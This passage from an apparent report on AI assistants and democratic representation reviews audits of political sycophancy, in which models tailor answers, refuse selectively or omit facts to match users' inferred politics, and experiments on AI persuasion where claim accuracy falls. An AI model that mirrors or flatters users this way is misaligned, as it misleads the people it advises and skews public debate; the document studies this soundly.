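Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest an economic reason for such differences. Outsiders mostly audit models in English, so developers have more to gain from taking care with English answers, and users of other languages cannot protest about differences they never see. This remains a hypothesis, because the team had no data on what developers spend on each language. They contrast their results with *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), which used statements from voting advice applications in five Western European languages and found very few differences. It also found that training models on political data in English changed their answers by almost the same amount in all five languages. If commercial models behave similarly, a developer that adjusts its assistant in response to complaints from Americans may also change what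 it tells Germans and Spaniards.

A model's country of origin can matter on some subjects. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed on several political issues and that GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same stance on all of them. Most models were critical of the Chinese government, but DeepSeek supported it on four questions and Mistral on two. Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire was unlikely to reveal such a difference.

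Developers' own methods may help keep assistants alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data, found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of many leading models. The usual ways of collecting preferences miss this variety, because raters choosing between similar answers can't show that they would have preferred something else.

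These experiments generally made models pick a side, which assistants do less often in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* explains that ChatGPT's objective default is to help users explore several perspectives. Giving everyone the same range of arguments is much easier to defend than giving everyone the same verdict. But the choice of arguments is also a default, and a list drawn from English-language debates could leave out the objection that matters most where the dam would be built.

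### Lawyers and doctors

A lawyer argues for whichever client hires her, and a doctor gives different patients different advice. Nobody expects either of them to find one position for all the people they serve. If assistants are like lawyers and doctors in this way, not having to combine users' views into one position is an advantage. Forty people who oppose a dam may never elect a legislator who shares their view, but an assistant can help each of them immediately.

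The comparison with doctors supports tailoring answers to people's circumstances but not to their opinions. A doctor prescribes different drugs to two patients because their bodies differ, but she does not tell a patient who distrusts vaccines that they don't work. An assistant should likewise give different answers to a farmer and a factory owner who ask how the dam would affect them. But whether the country should build the dam concerns everyone, and the right answer does not depend on what the user already believes. Advice that is good for each person can also cause harm overall when one adviser serves millions. Antibiotics may help each patient a little, but if doctors prescribe them too freely, resistant bacteria spread and everyone is worse off.

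Lawyers can be partisan because a court hears the other side and a judge decides. Professional rules also generally stop a lawyer from representing both sides of a case, whereas an assistant may advise both sides on the dam in the same afternoon. An assistant can still work as an advocate when its user is going to face her opponents. Someone who wants to speak against the dam at a public hearing can reasonably ask for only the best case against it. Her neighbour can get equally good help with a speech in favour, and the council will hear both.

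## Publicity: private conversation and public debate

Elected representatives do much of their arguing in front of opponents and reporters, while an assistant's answer usually has one reader. When two neighbours speak about a proposed dam at a council meeting, the council can weigh their speeches against each other, and each neighbour can answer the other. If both had only asked an assistant whether the dam was a good idea, neither would know what it had told the other.

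### Why representatives argue in public

The fourth of Bernard Manin's principles of representative government is trial by discussion, in which debate tests proposals but need not produce them. A minister may design a fuel tax alone, but it cannot become law until a majority of the assembly has heard the arguments and consented to it. The test works because some members want the proposal to fail.

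Publicity lets people outside the chamber test politicians too. If a member tells hauliers that she opposes the fuel tax and tells an environmental group that she supports it, a rival who obtains both speeches can read them out together. Voters can compare her latest speech with her campaign promises and votes. She has a reason to be consistent even if nobody checks, because she cannot predict which speech someone will look up.

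Publicity also limits the reasons a speaker can use. Suppose a member who owns a haulage firm opposes the fuel tax because it would cost him money. That gives nobody else a reason to agree with him, so in the chamber he argues that the tax would hurt rural families. His argument then constrains him even though he is insincere, an effect the political theorist Jon Elster called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He will look like an opportunist if he votes against a rural bus subsidy a month later. Listeners will also see through an argument that fits his own interest too exactly, so he may have to support a concession to rural drivers that does nothing for his lorries. Either way, he serves rural families a little better than he otherwise would.

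Elster's mechanism needs an audience that remembers what the speaker said and includes people with different interests. A haulier talking privately with an assistant is not such an audience. The assistant can tell him that the tax is unfair to hauliers, which he will readily accept, and a minute later tell a bus passenger that cheap fuel is unfair to people without cars. Each answer might be a reasonable opening argument in a public debate, but nobody asks the assistant to reconcile them, so it never has to find reasons that would satisfy both people.

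### What closed doors allow

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret. Madison later said that the convention would never have adopted a constitution if it had debated in public. A delegate who had committed himself publicly would have felt bound to defend his first position, but in private he could change his mind after hearing a better argument. Elster compared these debates with those of the French assembly of 1789, which sat before crowded galleries. He thought the American debates were better argued and the French ones were full of demagoguery. Secrecy also made it easier to issue threats. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might turn to a foreign ally if the large states overrode them.

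Simone Chambers, a theorist of deliberation, explained this mixed record in *Behind Closed Doors* (2004). People who have to defend their views examine them more carefully, which Chambers calls the Socratic benefit of deliberation. People who have to defend them to everybody also look for reasons that serve the common good, which she calls the democratic benefit. Closed settings tend to help with careful examination, because participants can think aloud and back down without embarrassment, but a small group may settle on whatever suits its members. Speakers in public have to address everyone, but they are tempted to offer shallow reasons that flatter the crowd or protect their own image.

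A private conversation with an assistant ought to help a user examine her views carefully. She can admit that she does not know how a fuel tax works, or try out an unpopular argument and drop it, without being held to it. But she benefits only if the assistant challenges her, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation. An assistant that mirrors its user brings into private conversation the flattery that Chambers associates with crowds. It neither examines her views carefully nor gives her a reason to consider anyone else's.

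The secret ballot is the strongest case for privacy in politics. In Burke's Bristol, people voted openly, and printers published lists of who had voted for whom. John Stuart Mill still defended open voting in 1861, arguing that a vote affects other people and that a voter who has to answer for it will think about more than his own advantage. Britain nevertheless adopted the secret ballot in 1872, because landlords and employers could punish people who voted against their wishes. Lord Verney's tenants at Wendover would have found it much easier to defy him in secret. Confidential advice has a similar justification, since a client who fears exposure will not tell her lawyer everything the lawyer needs to know.

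Democracies that keep voters' ballots secret still publish legislators' votes. Voters need protection from people with power over them, while the public needs to see how legislators use their power. The same reasoning supports keeping the user's side of a conversation private, but it doesn't justify a developer hiding how its assistant behaves. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an assistant's answers often reveal what users asked, so publishing all of them would expose those users.

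### Opposite letters to the same senators

Politicians also talk to people one at a time, and not everything they do is public. The House of Commons did not begin publishing official lists of how its members voted until 1836, long after Burke had left. Even now, when a constituent writes to her representative, her neighbours do not see the reply.

Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, tested how US senators explain their votes in letters to constituents. After a failed procedural vote had effectively killed an immigration reform bill, the team sent each of the 100 senators two letters from constituents in the senator's own state, one supporting immigration reform and one opposing it. Senators were as likely to answer a constituent who disagreed with them as one who agreed, and as likely to tell her how they had voted. But they mentioned different facts alongside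 the vote depending on the constituent's view. A senator who had supported the bill would say so to an opponent of reform, then mention amendments that funded more border security. A senator who had opposed it would tell a supporter of reform about his efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers.

The team then showed ordinary people examples of the real replies. Readers were more likely to support a legislator whose letter included these tailored additions than one who simply explained the vote. Many readers of the tailored letters also misreported how the legislator had voted, although the letters stated it. Elected politicians have therefore long tailored what they say in private, and doing so wins support even when they hide nothing.

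Each senator, however, had cast one vote and did not tell one constituent yes and another no. A constituent who misunderstood her letter could look up the vote, and so could a journalist. A user can post her assistant's answer online as easily as a constituent can show someone a letter, but there is no vote to check the answer against. An assistant could also do exactly what the senators did. It could give two users the same position on immigration but tell one about border security and the other about family reunification. Both accounts would be true, and each user would think the assistant leaned her way.

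### What users bring to private conversations

How much this matters depends partly on how often people discuss politics with assistants. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations held between 2023 and 2025, using three public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who used a public ChatGPT service and agreed to their release. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site for comparing models, and ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public through a link. Two AI models labelled the users' messages, and Zu checked the labels against 3,000 messages coded by hand.

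Political content appeared in 3.9 per cent of the conversations, under a broad definition that includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. Most of the roughly 249,000 political messages were practical requests, with 64.7 per cent asking for information or an explanation, 13.0 per cent for help with writing and 11.8 per cent for help with a document. Only 9.4 per cent expressed an opinion or made an argument. In WildChat, the largest collection, 3.3 per cent of conversations were political and 8.2 per cent of those contained a stated opinion. An assistant that could only mirror users' stated political opinions would therefore have one to mirror in roughly 3 of every 1,000 conversations.

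American users became more opinionated after the 2024 presidential election. Zu compared WildChat conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner on 6 November. The political share of conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points among US users and by 1.0 point elsewhere. Among Americans' political conversations, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Neither share changed significantly outside the United States. Zu also found increases after moving the cut-off six hours earlier, when results were already coming in, so the change cannot be tied exactly to the declaration. Even so, private conversations became more partisan when partisan feeling was high, which is also when an assistant that mirrors its users would have the most partisanship to reflect.

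These collections are a poor sample of private use. Everyone in them had agreed to publication, accepted a research site's terms or chosen to share the conversation, and people with sensitive questions probably avoided all three. A far higher proportion of shared conversations were political, at 18.7 per cent, and 27.8 per cent of the political ones contained a stated opinion. Zu connects this with the presence of an audience. But people normally share a conversation after having it, so the figures may reflect what they like to display more than how an audience changes what they say. The labels also tend to include too much. In the hand-coded set, human coders rejected 23 per cent of the model's "political" labels.

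In WildChat, 4.0 per cent of conversations in authoritarian countries were political, compared with 3.1 per cent in free ones. This fits the argument for privacy, since people may use assistants to ask what they could not safely ask elsewhere. But Zu cautions that people who reach an assistant in a restricted country may be unusually interested in politics.

Zu coded only the users' messages, so the study contains no evidence about whether assistants gave different people different answers.

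### Audits by stated identity

Grose and colleagues detected the senators' tailoring by sending matched letters, and the same method works on assistants. An auditor invents users who differ only in their politics, has each ask the same question, and compares the answers. Researchers have long used this design to detect discrimination, for example by sending employers the same CV under names that suggest different races. Because assistants' answers also vary by chance, two users who compare screenshots learn little, and an auditor has to repeat each conversation many times.

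An audit judges an assistant by its answers to all kinds of users. Mansbridge (2003) argued in *Rethinking Representation* that some forms of representation need similarly broad criteria, which apply to the whole system and not just to one representative and one constituent.

The simplest audits add a sentence about the asker. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the range fell to 14 to 43 per cent. Replacing "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat" raised it to 85 to 93 per cent. On the team's main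 measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

That sentence is ambiguous, because a model could read it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, and that models following instructions would not behave this way. But if every model were trying to give a typical Republican answer, the ones that started furthest from it would also have the furthest to move. The experiment shows that a stated identity can have a large effect, but not how much of that effect comes from pleasing the user.

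Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids the ambiguity and provides the best evidence so far. The audit covered recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and Timoneda registered the design before collecting the data. Invented users revealed their views through small talk over seven messages, without naming a party. Each then asked a plain question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. There were 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of assistant, topic and type of user. Two AI models scored the answers, and on a subset their scores correlated at 0.74 with those of a human coder.

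Timoneda recorded separately whether an assistant took a side and which side it took. An answer that set out both positions without choosing counted as a refusal. The table gives the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Assistant | Answers that took no side | Average position when it did, from lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
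| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Near the middle |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

To measure tailoring, Timoneda fitted a line to the answers that took a side,

$$s = \alpha + \beta u$$

where $s$ is the position and $u$ is the user's identity, from −2 for strongly conservative to +2 for strongly liberal, with an adjustment for how often the user had pressed. If $\beta$ is zero, the user's politics make no difference. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.79, so the answer moved by about three points from one end of the political range to the other. This is tailoring, but it falls short of full mirroring. Strongly liberal users heard that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while strongly conservative users got answers that averaged out near the middle. Timoneda notes that OpenAI's published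 rules contain nothing on how to treat a user whose politics the model has inferred.

The other assistants' figures rest on far fewer answers. When Timoneda assigned every refusal the score that would most weaken the result, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion survived. Assistants can also refuse some users more often than others. Claude took a side in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. A liberal user who received a careful summary of both positions had no way of knowing that Claude was more willing to take a side with strongly conservative users.

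Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and all six assistants shifted their answers towards the user's taste. They could evidently detect a preference and go along with it, so their restraint on abortion must come from how developers trained or instructed them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position whoever was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. It was also the only one to adapt its answer on gun control to users who had discussed only abortion, which means it had inferred the rest of their politics.

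### What audits miss

Auditors usually try to measure an assistant's default position by asking a bare question, but Törnberg and Schimmel found that even a bare question gives the model information about the asker. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75 per cent of cases, the models predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. This may have little effect on the measured default, though. Answers hardly changed when the asker claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, so the models' lean to the left does not seem to depend on identifying the asker as an auditor.

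Auditors must also decide what the invented user reveals about their politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with political labels and with stated opinions. Models that shifted more in response to labels tended to shift less in response to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 shifted strongly towards the views it associated with a label but away from the opinions users stated. An audit that used only stated opinions would have rated it fairly resistant to sycophancy.

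Tailoring to labels was also harder to see. AI judges found that answers left out one side's facts 9 per cent of the time when the model was given nothing about the user, 20 per cent when it was given a label and 28 per cent when it was given the user's opinion. Fu and colleagues told the models to give an opinion and not to mention the user's social category, which may have encouraged tailoring that users wouldn't notice. They tested only single replies and expect more of it in longer conversations.

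*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a study of real users' chat histories, which are longer than those of invented users. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then generated new answers with and without each student's history. In personal advice, a memory profile distilled from the history increased undue agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

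The results for politics were different. Students rated how far the models' political explanations reflected their own views, and the match improved with their history only if the model had inferred their politics correctly, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini had a somewhat accurate idea of the politics of 71 per cent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 of 45 per cent. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, but newer models that infer users' politics better would presumably tailor their explanations more, unless their developers prevented it.

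Timoneda's invented users had no history before the first message. The audit also used the commercial models' programming interfaces (APIs), which leave out the memory and standing instructions of the consumer apps. Testing the apps themselves takes more work. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used three new ChatGPT accounts. Two had the memory feature on, one for a Republican persona and one for a Democratic persona, and the third had no memory, for comparison. Three accounts are enough to see whether memory can matter, but too few to estimate how often it does.

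A senator's vote stays on the record, but an audit of an AI assistant describes only the version tested. Timoneda compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. The average position hardly changed between the two releases, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed this difference.

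## Influencing opinion and making law

A senator's vote affects people who never wrote to her, because it can help to pass a law that they must obey. An assistant that gives a liberal and a conservative different answers on abortion has not changed the law for either of them. This difference may seem to settle whether an assistant needs anyone's authorisation. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

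1. Representatives need a mandate because they make laws that bind people who disagree.
2. An assistant's answer binds nobody.
3. So an assistant needs no mandate.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a mandate is needed only for making decisions that bind people. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, although the two stated premises also need some qualification.

### When an answer can bind

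One legislator's vote seldom decides whether a bill passes, and much of what she does, including giving speeches and writing letters, binds nobody. Judges and juries make binding decisions without winning an election, though under laws that a legislature passed. So anyone who takes part in binding decisions needs a mandate, and an election is the most direct way to get one but not the only way.

An assistant's answer usually binds nobody, but it can when somebody with authority adopts it. Governments already use automated systems to help allocate housing, visas and welfare, and to inform bail and parole decisions. If an official accepts a model's recommendation without checking it, the applicant is bound by it. But the official's authority makes the decision binding, so the official has to answer for it. AI proxies that vote or negotiate for their users are a similar case.

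Refusals are harder to classify. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, points out that developers use AI models to govern users when the models refuse requests that break the terms of service, because a refusal removes an option. For example, an assistant may refuse to help a user write a leaflet mocking a minister. She can still write it herself or try another assistant, whereas a law against such leaflets would forbid her from producing one at all. So the premise holds for ordinary conversations about politics.

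### Influence as a form of power

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that people can have power over others without binding them. On his account, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. If she wants his company's secrets, she can change his options by threatening to have his arm broken, or change his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society. Lazar counts both as exercises of power, and he considers ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

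Even showing someone good evidence can be a form of power for Lazar, who does not think power is necessarily bad. He measures how much power matters by its degree (how strongly one party can affect another), its scope (how much of the other's life the effect reaches) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same party). A small effect on each person can add up. Lazar's example is an evenly divided electorate in which someone can move every voter by a fraction of a per cent. In an electorate of 30 million, raising each voter's chance of voting yes by half a percentage point would turn a tie into a majority of about 300,000.

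That calculation assumes that the assistant reaches everyone and pushes them all the same way. If only a tenth of the voters asked it about the question, the majority would be about 30,000. Zu found political content in only about 4 per cent of conversations. An assistant that mirrors its users would push supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so its effects on an evenly divided electorate would roughly cancel out. Lazar's example is therefore more worrying for an assistant that has a default position, or one that accommodates only one side, as the newer version of Grok did in Timoneda's audit. Mirroring may still do harm by hardening opinions without changing the totals.

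Influence also helps determine binding decisions before they are made. *Polarization by Design* (2025) formally models an elite that needs majority support to enact a policy and can pay to shift public opinion. Opinions change slowly, so the elite's efforts to shift them now affect which laws it can pass later. In such a model, the persuasion that makes a law possible is an exercise of power, as the law itself is.

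However, this objection does not show that an assistant needs a mandate to discuss politics. Newspapers also influence elections, and they need no mandate. If influence required one, people could publish political arguments only with the majority's permission, and the majority could silence its critics. The argument is right that an assistant needs no mandate, but the reason is that everyone in a democracy may try to influence opinion, not that influence is harmless.

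A developer may still have something to justify, despite this argument. The comparison with a newspaper is imperfect by Lazar's three measures. The same assistant may advise a user on her tax return, her medication and her vote, so it has a wider scope than any newspaper, and its developer may reach more people than any editor. Lazar thinks developers hold the power if they effectively control what an assistant does, but that the system itself may hold power if it acts at a speed and scale beyond their control. Developers seem to have enough control over an assistant's stance on immigration to be responsible for it, since Timoneda's results differed so much between companies.

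### Keeping models out of formal decisions

If binding decisions and influence call for different treatment, one solution is to allow AI models in one and exclude them from the other. Lazar and Manuali (2024) defend a version of this in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They reviewed projects from roughly the year after GPT-4's release and found that researchers had used language models to summarise what people had said, combine opinions into a shared statement, stand in for individuals by predicting their preferences, or facilitate discussion.

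Lazar and Manuali conclude that models should be kept well clear of formal decision-making. Some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and automating them would lose that value. People who disagree deeply and have unequal power also need fair and transparent procedures to settle their conflicts, and a model's output cannot replace those procedures. But Lazar and Manuali think models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues adopt the same division.

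The boundary between influencing opinion and making law is hard to draw in practice. Governments that consult the public on a dam may receive thousands of submissions, and officials who read them will miss things and bring their own biases. A model could read and summarise the submissions instead, but Lazar and Manuali observe that summarising, taken to its limit, is a decision procedure, because it converts many views into one output. A minister who reads only the summary will believe that the public wants whatever it reports, so the model helps determine her decision even though she is the one who makes it.

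In *Generative Social Choice*, one of the projects that Lazar and Manuali discuss, researchers collected people's opinions and asked GPT-4 to write new statements that would attract wider support than anything the participants had written. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is an impressive result for a discussion aid, but it would be a poor reason to let the statements replace a vote, since people on both sides can feel well described and still disagree about the law.

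Even a perfectly clear boundary would not address assistants' influence on opinion. People form the opinions they later vote on in the informal public sphere, and Lazar, in other work, locates the power of assistants there. So developers can use the rule to decide where models may be useful, but not how a model should answer a user who asks about the dam. How much care that answer needs depends partly on how much assistants change people's minds.

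### Models that researchers told to persuade

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers give a model a position and tell it to win people over. These experiments measure how a campaign or developer could deliberately use a model to persuade people, but they provide much less evidence about the influence of ordinary answers.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The typical condition moved people 9.4 points further than the control group, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than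 a 200-word message it had written, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The team then examined what makes a model persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. On the worry that assistants will use what they know about a user to persuade her, the evidence so far suggests that this knowledge adds little to an argument already well supported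 with facts.

Across the experiments, an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals judged 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

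Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Newsweek's *Why Chatbots Could Influence the Next Election* (2025) reported measurable changes in voters' preferences. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around ten points.

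*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. In three experiments, the team matched people with either an AI model or a human for a text conversation about a British policy, without telling them which. Others had a comparison conversation about something non-political, and 4,055 people took part in total. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's opinions relative to the non-political conversations.

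| Persuader | Shift towards the assigned view (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a public persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in an unrestricted conversation and about 12 when the team slowed it down. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, and a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

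Changing an opinion is easier than changing what someone does. The team therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which 2,888 people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models were instructed to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, that study found that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best are less effective at producing action.

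When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A two-point shift from one conversation could still matter in a close vote, but the experiments paid people to talk about politics for a quarter of an hour, and few voters will do that unprompted. It is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and the answer matters more for an assistant that people use every day than for a campaign.

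Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how power could become concentrated even if everyone has the same AI: developers could affect the outcome of political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Lazar raises the same concern about concentration, and Hackenburg and colleagues quantify it. A developer could even have this effect by accident, if its model helped one side's campaigners and refused the other's.

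### What ordinary answers do

A user who asks whether her country should raise the fuel tax is not usually talking to a model instructed to persuade her. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied a situation closer to hers in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. A control group talked with the same models about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

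After ordinary conversations with AI assistants, people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions of American politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI policy. These averages count changes in either direction, and some of the change would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. The changes were statistically distinguishable from the control group's, so the conversations did influence opinion, but the changes were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers tell models to persuade.

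To judge whether the influence was good, the team compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. After talking to a model, people's opinions tended to shift in the same direction as after a deliberative poll on the same proposals. The control group showed no such pattern. People who disagree about policy can still accept this standard if they agree that the polls are a fair way to change one's mind. But a very different process can produce a similar result, and the team warns developers against training models to score well on the measure.

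Deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by about 0.31 points on average, but conversations with a model did not. The spread of opinions narrowed in the polls and widened slightly in the conversations, although the widening was not clearly greater than in the control group (p = 0.07). One possible explanation is that poll participants have to listen to their opponents, whereas people talking to a model only get a description of them.

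Ordinary answers can also inform people. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that Britons learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web. They suggest that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) examined models with a partisan slant. Participants divided a public budget among areas such as welfare, asked the model for advice in at least three exchanges, and then divided the budget again. The slant affected their decisions. An assistant whose advice leans one way can therefore persuade the people who consult it, even without an instruction to do so.

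### Advice on how to vote

An AI assistant's answer comes closest to a binding decision when a user asks whom to vote for. She may vote a few minutes after reading the reply, and her vote will help choose a government. In the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election, researchers gave invented voter profiles to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. According to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning views.

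The researchers trace this largely to which sources the models could access. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay by one of them, explains that news organisations increasingly block the software that collects pages for AI companies, while some campaign websites remain open. Models then treat the campaigns' claims as neutral information. They also avoid the appearance of bias so strongly that they often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them. If this is right, news organisations' decisions about how to protect their business helped determine which party an assistant recommended, possibly without anyone at the AI companies choosing it.

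That undermines the idea that neutrality depends mainly on a developer's good intentions. It also shows that voting advice can matter without being binding, since the same recommendation to real left-leaning voters could shift seats among the parties of the left. The experiment measured what models recommended, not whether anyone followed the advice.

People disagree about how much such advice has affected elections so far. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people overestimated the influence of generative AI on the 2024 elections, because mass persuasion is difficult, campaigns have trouble reaching the people they want, and using AI to target messages at narrow groups does little. This fits the small gains from personalisation in the experiments and the difficulty of holding someone's attention for a quarter of an hour. But the argument mostly concerns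 messages that campaigns send to voters, and people who ask an assistant for advice are already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will be a further test, and campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

### Representatives shape opinion too

Representatives both make law and influence opinion, although the comparison so far has treated the first as their job and the second as the assistant's. The political theorist Lisa Disch argues that some of constituents' preferences do not exist until someone represents them. For example, a politician who campaigns for hauliers may show drivers who had never thought of themselves as a group that they share an interest in the fuel tax. Wolkenstein and Wratil (2025), in *Political Representation as Communicative Practice*, build on this work to describe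 representation as a relationship in which citizens and politicians influence each other. They also describe research on American presidents who used opinion polls mainly to find the wording that would persuade voters.

Disch's view is a problem for the simplest idea of a delegate. If representatives help create the preferences they then follow, a law that matches public opinion does not show that the public is in charge. Disch therefore judges a political system by whether it provokes people to object to how others represent them. An assistant that mirrors its users does badly by this standard because it gives them nothing to object to. It also repeats opinions that may have come from politicians.

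In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) tested whether representatives influence their constituents' opinions. American state legislators agreed to send constituents official letters whose contents the researchers varied at random. Some letters only stated the legislator's position on an issue, while others gave extensive reasons for it. Constituents often adopted the position, even when the letter offered little justification, and those who had disagreed did not think worse of the legislator afterwards.

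The AI models in Hackenburg's experiments were most persuasive when they supplied a great many claims, whereas the legislators' letters worked with hardly any argument. Broockman and Butler interpret their result as deference, meaning that voters trust their representative's judgment on matters they have not thought about much. Users who rely on an assistant for everything else may come to defer to it on politics as well, and then its short answers would also influence them. The experiments with strangers and one-off conversations could not detect this.

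The letters also count against a strict version of the objection from power, which holds that influencing voters before they vote is illegitimate without a mandate to do so. On that view, politicians would need a mandate to change the opinions by which voters will judge them, and an election is a strange way to grant one. Democracies tolerate this influence because other politicians are trying to influence the same voters in the opposite direction. When many people each consult an assistant alone, its developer has no such opponent in the conversation, and this sets the assistant's influence apart more than the fact that nobody voted for it.

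### An adviser who wants to please

Assistants that flatter people may make them surer of what they already think, rather than persuade them of a new view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI adviser that knows more than the user about some fact that affects what is best for her. The adviser aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well off, so it has a reason to slant its advice towards what she would like to believe.

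A simple example shows why this matters. A user is 70 per cent confident that immigration lowers wages in her trade, and she asks an adviser who gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time. The adviser says yes. By Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a belief, her confidence should become

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90$$

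Now suppose the adviser always agrees with whoever is asking. It would have said yes whether or not the claim was true, so both 0.8 and 0.2 become 1. She has learned nothing about the claim and should stay at 70 per cent, but if she mistakes this adviser for the accurate one, she will move to 90 per cent.

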